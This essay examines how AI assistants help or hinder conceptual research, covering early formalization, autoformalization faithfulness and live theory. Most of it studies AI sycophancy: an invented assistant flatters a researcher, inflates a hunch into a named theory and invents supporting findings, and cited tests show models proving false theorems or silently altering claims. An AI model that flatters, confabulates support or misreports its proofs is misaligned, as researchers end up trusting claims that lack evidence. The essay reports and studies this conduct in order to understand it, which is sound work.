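*Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* argues that Lakatos credits his own method too much for changes like this. That seems right, since the fluid school of electricity got a better theory by building the Leyden jar, without first refuting a theorem.

### The case for formalizing early

A vague idea may never become clear on its own, and its wording can hide a contradiction. Carnap's work on confirmation is an example. Scientists often talk about evidence confirming a theory, and two rules about this sound obvious. The first is that evidence confirms any theory that implies it. The second is that whatever confirms a theory also confirms everything the theory implies.

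Together, the two rules imply that any statement confirms any other. For example, the theory "it rained in Oslo today and the moon is made of cheese" implies that it rained in Oslo, so by the first rule the rain confirms the theory. The theory also implies that the moon is made of cheese, so by the second rule the rain confirms that too.

Carnap found that "confirms" had two meanings. It can mean that evidence E makes a theory H more probable than it was, P(H | E) > P(H), or that H is probable given E, so that P(H | E) is above some threshold such as 90%. A medical test result that raises the probability of a disease from 1% to 20% confirms it in the first sense but not in the second. Leaving aside statements that were certain or impossible to begin with, the first rule holds only for the first sense and the second rule only for the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,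 Carnap did not properly distinguish the two senses in some parts of the first edition of his own book.

An informal discussion could have gone on for years without finding this ambiguity, because each rule sounds right when someone says it. It took two formulas to make the ambiguity easy to see. An assistant that had offered only the threshold version would have produced a consistent theory that left out half of what scientists mean.

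Some psychologists complain that many of their field's theories are loose verbal claims that fit almost any result. One proposed remedy is to write the theories as equations or simulations, even rough ones. For example, a familiar claim is that fear leads people to avoid things and that avoidance keeps the fear going. If each unit of fear causes 0.8 units of avoidance, and each unit of avoidance causes 0.9 units of fear the next day, fear falls to 72% of its previous level every day, and only about 4% is left after ten days. If both numbers are 1.1, fear grows by 21% a day and is nearly seven times as large after ten days.

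Neither result is the lasting, fairly steady fear that the theory was supposed to explain. The model produces steady fear only if the two numbers multiply to exactly 1, which would be an odd coincidence, or if the theorist adds something like a ceiling. Five minutes of arithmetic therefore shows that the explanation is incomplete, though the phrase "vicious circle" makes it sound finished. The model is crude, but the theorist can use it to decide what to think about next.

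Critics reply that psychologists need better concepts and more reliable observations before they need equations. Representing fear as a number assumes that fear comes in amounts and that someone knows how to measure them, so the model may be exact about the wrong thing. Both sides have a point, but they are mostly talking about different uses of the model. The small model is excellent for finding out what a verbal theory leaves open, but worthless for measuring anyone's fear.

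Early formalization also makes failure more informative. Lakatos's teacher is willing to "prove" even a false conjecture, because the proof breaks it into smaller claims. The hollow cube then shows the class which claim is false, because what remains after cutting out a face can't be stretched into one flat sheet. Without the proof, they would have learned only that the conjecture has an exception.

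Abram Demski, who does mathematical and philosophical research on AI alignment, was puzzled that language models helped him with programming but not with his research, since both involve turning plain descriptions into formal ones. One of his suggestions was to connect a model to a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a formal proof, and teach the model to selectively formalize what the user is reasoning about.

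"Selectively" is important here. In the optimization example, the model could formalize the claim that a system which never merges states can't squeeze many states into fewer, because the claim is clear and a checked proof would be useful whatever optimization turns out to be. It could leave "steering" in English, with a note that nobody has formalized it yet. Models have become far better at proofs since Demski made the suggestion, when Claude 3 was new, but deciding what to leave informal still depends on judgement.

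### What a checked proof leaves open

The most attractive argument for formalizing is that it gives people less to check. Miranda (2026) uses Fermat's Last Theorem as an example in *Asking the Right Question*. The proof is long and beyond most readers, but the statement is short. If someone writes both in Lean, a proof assistant, the software can check the proof, and people only have to check that the Lean statement means what the theorem means. Miranda thinks this could work far beyond mathematics, and doesn't rule out formalizing even love. But he warns that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof.

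Researchers who work on autoformalization, the automatic translation of informal language into a formal one, study how often models get the statement wrong. Lean rejects a statement that breaks its rules, but it accepts a well-formed statement that doesn't mean what was intended. *Sage* (2026), which describes a system for correcting such translations, notes that a draft can drop an essential assumption or make the claim trivial and still pass.

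A small change in word order can change what a statement claims. "One treatment cures every disease" is a much stronger claim than "every disease has a treatment that cures it." Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, list this among the common ways a formal statement drifts from its source. They test a translation by its consequences. A model generates statements that should or should not follow from the original sentence, and software then tries to prove their connections to the formal version. When the generated statements targeted the common errors, the method caught 89.6% of the drifted statements in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 3% of the good ones. A language model asked to judge the translations caught 63.3% of the drifted statements.

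*FormalRx* (2026) points out that when a model translates a formal statement back into English as a check, the translation can hide an error in the formalization, so that a wrong formula appears to agree with the original text. A researcher who asks the assistant to explain its own definition in plain words runs the same risk, because the explanation may describe the researcher's original idea rather than the definition.

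Definitions have had less attention than theorems. According to *MathAtlas* (2026), earlier work on whether formal translations preserve meaning concentrated on easier mathematics and did not test definitions. The *MathAtlas* test set of 200 items includes them. Definitions matter more than theorems for conceptual work, since a wrong definition changes the meaning of every theorem that uses it.

Context also makes ideas hard to formalize. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, argue that a mathematical statement gets its meaning partly from the surrounding material and from unwritten conventions. When a statement in their 460-item benchmark is ambiguous, they spell out the assumptions that fix one reading. They could do this because mathematicians mostly know their own conventions. It is harder in a field like agent foundations, where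 people still argue about what the conventions should be.

There is a deeper problem with carrying these methods over to conceptual work. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) defines a correct translation as a formula that is sound, meaning it allows only what the user intended, and complete, meaning it allows everything the user intended. One of the paper's examples is a task that asks for the last position at which a list of numbers drops, or −1 if the list never drops. Counting from zero, the right answer for the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3 is 1. One formula allows both 1 and −1 for this list, so it is complete but not sound. Another correctly finds the last drop but allows no answer for a list that never drops, so it is sound but not complete.

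No program can check soundness and completeness in this sense by itself, because only the user knows what they intended. For a list of numbers, this is a minor problem that a few examples will usually solve. But Altair doesn't yet know whether he intends to include the bottle cap, so he has no finished intention for the formula to match, and part of his job is to form one.

Mohammad and Sheikh's definition has a similar gap. They call a translation faithful if it is provably equivalent to nearly all the versions that competent mathematicians would accept. Suppose half of a field's experts accept one definition of optimization, half accept another, and the two aren't equivalent. No formula can then match more than half of the accepted versions, so none can count as faithful, however carefully the assistant writes it.

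These studies show that when models formalize sentences that are already fairly precise, they can write fluent, well-formed statements that miss the meaning. The studies don't give an error rate for vague ideas, and it isn't clear what such a rate would measure.

Models probably do no better with sentences that were vague to begin with, though this is a guess. A checked proof settles only the statement it proves. If the definition of optimization is wrong, correct theorems about B and T establish nothing about optimization.

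### Live theory

Some researchers would rather not settle on one formula. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) says that formal languages are usually less expressive than informal ones and can't capture every aspect of the original meaning. Live theory, a proposal by Sahil, Farr and other alignment researchers, is motivated by a similar worry.

In ordinary theoretical work, people find a common pattern, write it as a general formula, and apply it by filling in the variables. Supporters of a proposal called live theory compare this to a mass email that inserts each person's name after "Dear". A language model can instead take a description of what the sender wants to say and write a different email to each recipient. Live theory would do the same with ideas. Experts would write down an insight in a mixture of plain language, examples and mathematics, called a theory-prompt.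 People with a particular problem would describe their situation, and AI would produce a formalism to fit it. Researchers would share and revise the theory-prompt, and discard each formalism after use.

Their best example comes from economics and needed no AI. In *Inflation is Conflict*, Guido Lorenzoni and Iván Werning argue that the immediate cause of inflation is disagreement about relative prices. Suppose workers want a month's wage to buy 110 loaves of bread, and firms want it to buy 100. It buys 100 now, so the workers push their wage up by 10%. The firms then raise the price of bread by 10%. The wage buys 100 loaves again, wages and prices are both 10% higher, and the workers are as dissatisfied as before. Lorenzoni and Werning work out this idea in several models and present it as a framework more general than any of them.

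Farr and colleagues expect that concepts such as deception, harm and power-seeking will also have no single definition that suits every purpose. This is plausible, because "confirms" needed two definitions, and Lakatos describes how Euler's formula became different theorems in different branches of mathematics, depending on who proved it and how.

The economics example supports only part of the proposal, though. It shows that one informal insight can be worth keeping above several models, but not that an AI system can produce those models on demand, because two experts chose them and knew what each was for. Live theory would need a faithful translation every time someone used a theory-prompt, so each use would require checking a formula against an unfinished idea. It would also give up shared formulas. Two economists who use the same equation can find out that they disagree, but they may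 never notice if each has a custom-made model.

The proposal also assumes a period in which AI is fast, cheap and good at mathematics but only mildly creative, so people still have to supply the insight and judge what is relevant. "Mildly creative" already looks outdated as a description of AI's work on proofs. The assumption that people must judge relevance has held up better, if the physicists who complained about the models' taste are right.

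The most common objection is that live theory is itself vague. One sympathetic reader asked what exactly its supporters meant by "sensitivity", and another liked the ideas but wanted clearer core arguments. Even according to a friendly introduction to the subject, live theory barely exists yet. Supporters could respond by giving the same theory-prompt to several groups and checking whether the formalisms they get back agree about the cases that matter. This would be more convincing than answering that a demand for definitions misses the point of the project, because that answer could be used to protect any proposal from any criticism.

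An assistant today should keep the informal description and the examples in the same document as the formula. When they conflict with the formula, it shouldn't assume that the formula is right.

### When to formalize, and how many times

An assistant should formalize a vague idea when there is a question the informal wording can't answer and a list of cases that could show the formula to be wrong. It should check the formula against those cases before proving anything. If there is a question but no list, it should write two or more rough versions and use them to find the cases. If there is no question yet, it should leave the idea in words and work on examples.

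The first test is Carnap's advice to leave a concept alone until someone needs more precision. The second is whether the researcher has completed Carnap's informal step, which is to explain the concept using examples, including hard cases. An assistant can ask the researcher for a list of cases, or draft one for the researcher to correct. The list should include a few cases the researcher isn't sure about, because the obvious ones fit every definition, as the cube fits every definition of a polyhedron.

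This rule allows a lot of early formalization. It allows the fear model, which has a question to answer (whether the cycle sustains itself) and a case to reproduce (lasting fear). It also allows formalizing a clear claim inside an otherwise vague idea, as in Demski's proposal. It mainly excludes responding to one loose sentence with a polished page of axioms.

When the assistant does offer rival versions, it should say what each one loses. For Altair's description of optimization, it might offer these:

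| Formal version | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Every state in B ends up in a smaller set T | The ball that reaches the bottom of the hill from anywhere on the slope | Any sense of steering; the universe as a whole can't qualify |
| The same, but with states described coarsely, for example by temperature and pressure | The gas that settles to the same equilibrium from many starting points | A definite answer, because the result depends on who chooses the description |
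| The system still reaches T after something disturbs it on the way | Part of what "steering" suggests | A clear boundary, until someone says which disturbances count |
| Some part of the system represents T and acts to bring it about | The difference between a person and a ball | Biological evolution, which has no such part; it also needs a definition of "represents" |

The last column is the most useful. If Altair reads the fourth row and doesn't mind losing evolution, he has learned that he was thinking about planning all along. If he minds very much, he can drop that version before proving anything about it. The versions also have to differ on at least one case on the list, because if all four treated the ball, the gas, evolution and the universe the same way, those cases would give him no basis for choosing a definition.

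## How can an agreeable assistant make a weak idea look like a theory?

An assistant can make a vague idea look like a theory even without a formula. It may agree with a researcher's hunch, word it well and then build on its own wording. Each reply can look reasonable, but the researcher may end up with several pages that look like a theory and have no more evidence behind them than the hunch did.

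### From a hunch to a framework

Suppose a researcher in agent foundations tells an assistant that maybe an agent is just something you can't fool the same way twice. The assistant calls this a deep insight and restates it as "agency is adaptive resistance to repeated perturbation". The restatement covers different things, even though it sounds like a more polished version of the same thought. Fooling something means giving it a false belief, but you can perturb something that has no beliefs. A copper wire gets stiffer as someone bends it back and forth, so it could arguably count as an agent under the new definition.

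The researcher likes the new wording and asks for more. The assistant distinguishes three levels of resistance, names the result Perturbation Memory Theory and says it unifies findings from immunology and control theory. When the researcher worries that the idea may be trivial, the assistant replies that such doubts are typical of serious thinkers. The researcher then asks whether the theory holds up, and the assistant says yes because it finds no contradiction among the three levels.

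The three levels were unlikely to contradict each other, since the same model had written them all a few minutes earlier. Nobody has mentioned a counterexample, such as an uncle who falls for the same card trick every Christmas and is still an agent throughout. At the start, the researcher would have had to give up only one sentence in response to that example, but now it threatens a named theory.

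The assistant did three things here that people often lump together. It agreed with the claim. It polished the claim with smoother wording, a structure and a name. It also confabulated support, since nobody looked up the findings from immunology and control theory. An assistant can do one of these without the others. For example, it can polish an idea while warning that it is probably wrong, or agree with a bad idea in one word. MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy draws a related distinction between "verbal" sycophancy, which is flattery and a reassuring tone, and "numerical" sycophancy, which affects the truth of the answer itself. Polish can do damage without either, since even a dry, neutral summary can make a guess look like a result.

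Demski (2025), in *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, borrows the word "confabulation" from a colleague and thinks it fits much better than the usual "hallucination", which describes something a person perceives rather than something a model produces. Demski adds that both people and models tend to defend their confabulations when evidence contradicts them.

The word "sycophancy" is more contentious. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) reserves it for cases where the user gives a cue, the model shifts toward it, and the shift makes the answer worse. By that test, tidying up the researcher's sentence would have been fine if the meaning had stayed the same. In *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, Germani and Spitale (2026) object to the word altogether, because a sycophant flatters people for advantage and a language model has no such motive. They prefer "complacent", meaning that the model doesn't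 question what the user tells it or look for evidence against it. This describes the invented conversation well, because the assistant could fail the researcher just by missing the card trick, without any motive to flatter.

### What an approval is worth

An agreeable assistant's approval may be very weak evidence that an idea is good. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of a researcher's hunches are good, and the assistant approves 95% of the good ones and 85% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 hunches, it approves about 48 of the 50 good ones and 808 of the 950 bad ones. An approved hunch therefore has about a 5.6% chance of being good, up from 5%.

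Suppose 50 of 1,000 hunches are good. A more selective assistant approves 80% of the good hunches and 20% of the bad ones, or 40 good and 190 bad. It rejects more good hunches than an agreeable assistant does, but its approval raises the chance that a hunch is good from 5% to about 17%.

The bigger mistake comes from counting approvals. Each approval from the choosier assistant multiplies the odds that a hunch is good by 80/20, or 4, so three independent approvals raise the odds from 1:19 to 64:19, a probability of about 77%. If the researcher is really talking to the agreeable assistant, each approval multiplies the odds by only 95/85, or about 1.12, and three of them justify a probability of about 7%. Even 7% is too high, because it assumes that the three verdicts are independent. In the conversation about agents, each verdict relied on the one before, so the three were closer to a single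 approval.

An agreeable assistant's criticism is more informative than its praise. It rejects 5% of good hunches and 15% of bad ones, so if 5% of all hunches are good, a rejection lowers the chance that a hunch is good to about 1.7%.

In simulation, an agreeable assistant can mislead even a careful reasoner without making anything up. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who is weighing two hypotheses. In each round, the user voices one of them, hears one finding from a chatbot and updates by the rules of probability. When the chatbot always flatters and can invent findings, half of the simulated users become at least 99% sure of the false hypothesis within 100 rounds. Limiting the chatbot to true findings makes this rarer but doesn't prevent it.

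We can work out why from their settings. Each finding has a 60% chance of supporting the true hypothesis and a 40% chance of supporting the false one. The chatbot sees two findings per round and reports the one the user would prefer. If the user keeps voicing the false hypothesis, the chatbot can report a real finding that supports it whenever at least one of the two does, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). If the false hypothesis were true, a random sample of findings would support it only 60% of the time. A user who takes the reports for a random sample therefore sees slightly more support for the false hypothesis than they would expect if it were true.

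Users who know that the chatbot may be flattering them do better but are still vulnerable. But these users are mathematical models, so they can't ask a colleague or notice that both hypotheses are silly.

### What agreeable chatbots do to people

The experiment closest to conceptual work adapts a 1960 puzzle in which the psychologist Peter Wason gave people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to discover the rule behind them. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, ran it with 557 participants and a chatbot that supplied further examples. In their version, the rule was that all three numbers are even. The main difficulty is thinking of this rule, because 2, 4, 6 suggests a narrower one, such as "goes up by two".

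Batista and Griffiths told some chatbots to choose examples that fit a participant's guess about a number rule, others to choose examples that contradicted it, and others to use a fixed list of random even numbers. To someone who guesses "goes up by two", 8, 10, 12 looks like confirmation, while 2, 8, 14 shows that the guess is too narrow. A chatbot with no instructions about choosing examples made people less likely to find the rule and more confident. With random examples, people found the rule about five times as often.

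This can happen without anyone lying, because 8, 10, 12 does fit the rule. Someone who believes the examples are random also has good reason to become more confident, because several triples in a row would be unlikely to all go up by two by chance. A researcher who asks an assistant for examples of a new concept is in much the same position. But the puzzle has a correct answer and one decisive kind of counterexample, and Altair can't count on having either when he tries to define optimization.

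In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied a messier task, asking 24 undergraduates who were fairly new to machine learning to repair two faulty models with four planted errors each. Every student used an agreeable chatbot for one model and a corrective chatbot for the other. On average, students closed 49% of the performance gap between the broken model and a repaired one with the corrective chatbot, but only 5% with the agreeable one, which is statistically indistinguishable from no progress. They spent about 47% of their time with the agreeable chatbot following unhelpful advice, compared with 3% with the corrective one.

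Seventeen of the 24 students didn't notice that one chatbot was more agreeable, and the group rated the two about equally helpful and reliable. Some blamed themselves for asking bad questions. The agreeable chatbot confidently gave one student irrelevant code. The student spent several turns trying to make it run and later said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

The gap of 49% to 5% probably overstates what a less agreeable assistant could do for conceptual research. Bo and colleagues used a separate model with access to the planted errors to spot each student's misconceptions, and passed a list of these to both chatbots. No assistant can get such a list for an open question about agency. Experts also know more than the students did, and the agreeable chatbot did less harm to students who often used language models. On the other hand, a researcher with a new concept has no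 equivalent of the score the students could see when they ran their code.

Experiments on advice about personal conflicts are less closely related to research assistance, but they are larger. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models told the poster they were not in 51% of cases.

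In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those with a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality. By the time *Science* published the research in 2026, it covered more than 2,400 participants, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

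Of the findings, people's preference for the agreeable answers probably carries over best to research. A researcher who judges an assistant by how good its replies seem will tend to choose one that flatters, and training on human ratings also pushes models toward flattery. The effect on apologies is less relevant to research. Cheng and colleagues compared two kinds of chatbot, so their experiments don't show whether people would have been better off with no chatbot.

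Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, provide the best evidence against the view that agreeable chatbots drive people further apart. They had 1,500 people make decisions of 30 kinds, such as dividing an investment or forecasting the stock market, and included a group without a chatbot. Each participant first said which way they were leaning. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for that leaning than against it, yet it brought people who leaned opposite ways closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected people to move apart.

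Instructing a chatbot to flatter more weakened the effect, but people still moved no further apart than they would have without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann think users learn real information from the advice and allow for the flattery they are used to. Participants found the extra-flattering version less useful, which seems to conflict with Cheng's result. But Cheng and colleagues compared normal flattery with less, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with more, so perhaps people like roughly the amount they already get.

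This is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a biased assistant is worse than none. But the benefit seems to come from facts and counterarguments that the user lacked, and models have many more of these about investment than about a newly invented concept. When the concept is new, the assistant still flatters the user but offers much less useful information, so the benefit is probably smaller.

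### What the newest models do

Mathematics allows a cleaner test of the models themselves, because a false theorem stays false however keen the user is. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) turned 501 competition problems into plausible false statements and asked models to prove them. For example, they changed a problem about finding all functions that satisfy a certain equation into one about proving that a nonzero solution exists, although none does.

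GPT-5, the best of eleven models, produced a "proof" 28.5% of the time. Among problems that called for a proof, it did so for 21% of those whose original version it could solve and 47% of those it couldn't. This is a concern for research because people there mostly want help with problems that nobody can solve yet.

Another test by Petrov and colleagues resembles the conversation about agents. They edited the chat so that the false theorem appeared to be the model's own suggestion, then asked the model to prove it. The edit had little effect on GPT-5, but the weaker models gave false proofs more often than they did without it, by up to 15.6 percentage points.

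The best models of 2026 are much better at this. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) asks models to try to prove claims that recent papers have refuted. In the August edition of this test, called BrokenArXiv, GPT-6 Astra never claimed to have proved a false statement in 168 answers. It identified the statement as false 77 times and said it couldn't find a proof 91 times. Asking the model to "try" may help, since it implies that failure is acceptable.

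Other recent models do worse. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 39.8%, while a model that always admitted failure would score 66.7%. Some models silently repair the false claim by adding an assumption or reading a term differently, and call the change "standard". This would be hard to catch in conceptual work, where the meaning of a term may be what is under discussion. The assistant that replaced "fool" with "perturb" made the same kind of change.

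Proofs are an unusual case, because developers can train models against a checker. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary conversation, using prompts about 349 factual propositions. It varied how strongly the user seemed to believe each proposition and estimated how much confidence in it each answer conveyed. The score is the slope of the model's expressed belief against the user's, in log-odds, times 100. At 0 the user's opinion makes no difference, and at 100 the model's expressed belief shifts as much as the user's.

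All 18 models deferred more to users when given a task that took a claim for granted, such as writing a report, than when discussing the claim. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 28 for deference in discussion and 70 on tasks. If a model would put a claim at 50% when the user has no opinion, and the user seems 90% sure, a model with a score of 28 goes up to about 65%, and one with a score of 70 goes up to about 82%. Claude Fable 5 scored 1 in discussion, which is effectively zero, and 19 on tasks.

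Botas and colleagues counted only tasks where the truth of the claim matters, so they excluded requests such as talking points for a school debate. Their result suggests that an assistant is franker when a researcher asks "is this right?" than when the researcher asks it to write the idea up as a section of a paper. That is unfortunate, because researchers turn hunches into theories by writing them up.

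Average scores may also make models look steadier than they would be on conceptual questions. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports tests in which a user offered a fairly confident opinion about a described situation. Across ten models, the opinion shifted answers about 40 percentage points more when a model's repeated answers split nearly evenly than when they were consistent. Claude Opus 5 was an exception, and its answers didn't shift at all. Models answer most test questions consistently, which lowers the average shift. Conceptual questions like "does a bottle cap optimize?" are more likely to split a model's answers.

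None of these tests involved a researcher working with an assistant for a whole afternoon, so the best evidence for sycophantic crystallization as a whole process is indirect. Separate studies support most of the steps, but the evidence for the complete sequence is mainly anecdotal.

### Convincing or merely bad?

When Demski described a technical problem to a model and asked for a solution, he often got a plausible-looking proof that assumed, somewhere in the middle, what it was supposed to prove. He found this strange because published proofs consist mostly of valid steps, so he would expect a weak imitator to write valid steps and get stuck. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs briefly fooled him, and OpenAI's o1 fooled him for longer. He concluded that when convincingness and correctness conflict, the models strongly favour convincingness.

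A commenter replied that "AI that produces slop" is almost a synonym for AI that doesn't work very well. On this view, if an assistant fails to solve the problem, it hardly matters whether it gives a persuasive wrong answer or says "I don't know". Slop would not be a special problem, and better models would produce less of it.

Demski answered that an honest "I don't know" is much better than a persuasive wrong answer, because people act on the wrong answer. He partly agreed that this is an elicitation problem, since he thinks current training brings out convincingness and motivated reasoning. He told a story about a developer who tried a tool for building apps, thought it was magic, and lost enthusiasm over the next few hours as it failed on anything unusual. He worries about tools whose users would take months or years to become disappointed.

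The mathematics results suggest he was right about the distinction. In October's tests, Gemini 4 Argon found the correct answer to 83.0% of research-level problems and Claude Opus 5.5 to 79.8%. On false claims, Opus scored 77.8% and Gemini 39.8%. If slop were only a lack of ability, two models that solve problems about equally well shouldn't differ so much on false claims.

Demski was too pessimistic, at least in mathematics. He expected newer models to keep producing ever more convincing bad proofs, but Astra mostly reports when it can't find a proof. It's less clear whether models are as honest about arguments that software can't check. Before it was trained to judge arguments, the small Qwen model often gave top marks to other models' bad critiques.

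### False breakthroughs

Some people end up believing much stranger things than a doubtful theory of agents. Kartik Chandra and colleagues recount how Allan Brooks came to believe, over long conversations with a chatbot, that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. He eventually suspected that the chatbot was flattering him, but carried on anyway. Chandra and colleagues also cite almost 300 cases, collected by a group called the Human Line Project, in which long chats left people sure of something outlandish, such as a supposed discovery or revelation. A collection like this can't show how common the problem is.

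*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025), by the LessWrong author eggsyntax, lists warning signs. One is that the conversation is longer than eight turns or the model's memory is on. Others are that the person has never published in the area, and that the theory mixes several fields and uses words like "recursive", "fractal" and "quantum". The model may even have told the person that their own scepticism shows how sound the idea is.

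eggsyntax proposes three checks. The first takes minutes: give a written summary to a different model, ideally from a new account with no memory, and ask for a critical assessment without saying whose work it is. The person should decide how much weight to give the answer before reading it, and shouldn't take the criticism back to the original model, which will probably explain it away. The second check is to state a testable, quantitative hypothesis, publish the prediction in advance and run the experiment. Only then comes the third, which is to write the shortest possible account and politely ask scientists for feedback.

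Some evidence supports the fresh start. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) cites work by Kim and Khashabi, who found that models give in more often when a user presents an objection as conversational feedback than when they evaluate the same material as a task. Dana Calacci, who studies the social impact of AI, told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model. But a fresh model may share the first one's blind spots, and the suggested prompt's mention of people who have been fooled could nudge it toward a harsh verdict. It would be sensible to test the prompt first on a few ideas of known quality, to see whether the model can tell the strong ones from the weak ones.

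The second check drew the strongest objection. One commenter pointed out that much science has no quantitative hypothesis or experiment, such as a simpler explanation of existing results. The commenter would rather ask whether people know the state of the art and have done the hard work to make the idea useful to other scientists. eggsyntax largely agreed, but feared that anyone who had been fooled would claim the exception for themselves.

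Both have a point, which puts a researcher in a preparadigmatic field in a difficult position. Altair has no experiment to run next, but neither does someone with a worthless theory of everything. The commenter's questions distinguish these two cases better than the second check does. So would a list of hard cases written before the conversation began, because a theory that the assistant has inflated will usually have been tested only on examples that fit it.

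Experts can be fooled too, although another commenter doubted that anyone skilled enough to do novel research would be. Most experts probably won't end up where Brooks did, but bad proofs fooled Demski for a while in his own area of expertise, where he could check every line.

### Do the tests measure flattery?

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, say that researchers who study sycophancy don't agree on what they are measuring. Some tell the model about the user's background and check whether its answers shift to match. Some ask the model "are you sure?", some insert misleading words or images, and some have another model judge the answers. None of the studies they reviewed asked people whether the answers seemed flattering. They argue that researchers who don't ask this should use a plainer term, such as "agreeableness bias".

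Later work has filled part of this gap. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a psychometrically validated questionnaire. Botas and colleagues compared their automatic judges with human readers, though their questions were about confidence and belief, not flattery. But a measure based only on what people perceive can miss harm. Most of the students in the debugging experiment noticed nothing while the agreeable chatbot ruined their results.

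The "are you sure?" test has a different weakness, because a model that changes its answer might be deferring or might have had no stable answer to begin with. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a study by Laban and colleagues in which that question alone made models change 46% of their classifications, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. Models also respond differently to a question than to an assertion with the same content.

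*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) raises the hardest problem for conceptual work, which is how to tell sycophancy from reasonable updating. If Altair tells an assistant that by "steering" he means something that involves a plan, the assistant should change its mind about the ball rolling downhill. Botas and colleagues avoid the problem by removing prompts that contain new evidence. That works for claims about social media and anxiety, but a researcher explaining an idea gives new reasons in nearly every message, and someone has to judge whether each reason justifies the assistant's change of mind.

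### The opposite mistake

Telling the assistant to be harsh can make its rejections about as uninformative as the flatterer's approval was. Suppose it now rejects 95% of bad hunches and 85% of good ones. A rejection then lowers the chance that a hunch is good only from 5% to 4.5%, but a researcher who obeys every rejection will throw away 17 of every 20 good ideas.

Harshness is also easy to mistake for rigour. One student in the debugging experiment, who distrusted agreeable chatbots, would "rather have the chatbot be rude". But a chatbot can produce a fluent objection to anything on request, so a rude reply isn't necessarily a rigorous one. Even a correct objection may not help. Another student insisted that a model wasn't overfitting (learning its training data too closely). When the corrective chatbot said that it was, the student ignored the advice and marked the chatbot down as unreliable.

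Botas and colleagues warn that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs could score well on tests of sycophancy because it wouldn't follow the user's opinion, even though it might not respond to new evidence either. An assistant that ignores a user's reasons as well as their enthusiasm is not much use to someone still working out what they mean.

New ideas are especially vulnerable to criticism because nearly all of them, like the fluid theory of electricity, face an objection that looks fatal. eggsyntax warns about false breakthroughs but calls the exploration stage vital, and asks only that people know which stage they are in. None of the experiments described here measured how often a critical assistant talks a researcher out of a good idea. Such losses would be hard to detect because an abandoned idea leaves no failed theory behind.

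The example of the uncle and his card trick refutes the claim that an agent can't be fooled the same way twice. A contrarian assistant would probably have stopped there, but the researcher could still be right to connect agency with learning from mistakes.

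## Do assistants push researchers toward the same framings?

An assistant can avoid both flattering and attacking a new idea but still lose it by treating it as an old one. In a single conversation, only one researcher loses an idea, but if many researchers' assistants make the same mistake, the field can lose its rival framings.

### Mistaking a new idea for an old one

Kulveit calls this mistake conceptual rounding. Someone hears an idea that partly overlaps with a familiar one and simplifies it to the familiar one, losing whatever was different. His examples include two worries about AI systems. One is that training might produce a "mesa-optimizer", a learned component that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. The other is that a system might contain several agent-like parts whose goals conflict, perhaps because it picked up such conflicts from humans. A listener who rounds the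 second worry to the first will ask what the system's hidden goal is, even though the second worry implies that there may not be a single one.

The researcher who thought that an agent might be something you can't fool the same way twice could run into the same problem. An assistant might reply that this is just reinforcement learning, in which a system changes its behaviour in response to rewards and penalties. That would help if it was what the researcher meant. But people often see through a trick the second time even when falling for it did them no harm, and a system that learns only from penalties would have nothing to learn from in that case. If the conversation moves on to rewards, the researcher may never work out what they meant by "fool".

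Training on existing text can lead a model to mistake a new idea for a familiar one, because little has been written about the new idea and most of the text that resembles it is about older ideas. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* that training a model to predict the next word favours likely continuations over unusual ones. Suppose that of every 100 messages that sound like the researcher's, 95 are about reinforcement learning and five are about something new. A model that always assumes reinforcement learning will be right 95% of the time but wrong every time the message is about something new.

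Tuning a model on feedback may make this worse. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* describes 2025 research that simulated populations with language models and found less variety of concepts after this tuning.

There is less evidence from real conversations that models round unorthodox ideas to familiar ones. Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who complained that whenever he explored something slightly unorthodox, models "always just rehash the commonly accepted beliefs", as if there were nothing to explore. This is one person's experience with models that are now old. The closest behaviour that has been measured is in the mathematics tests, where some models reinterpreted a term in a false claim without acknowledging the change and called their reading "standard".

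Rounding is also often correct. People frequently reinvent ideas and tend to exaggerate what is new about their own version, so an assistant that recognizes the old idea can save them months. The agent foundations researcher who values models as "Google Search Plus Plus" relies on this ability. But Altair's list of cases shows that rounding can harm even an idea too vague to have definite boundaries.

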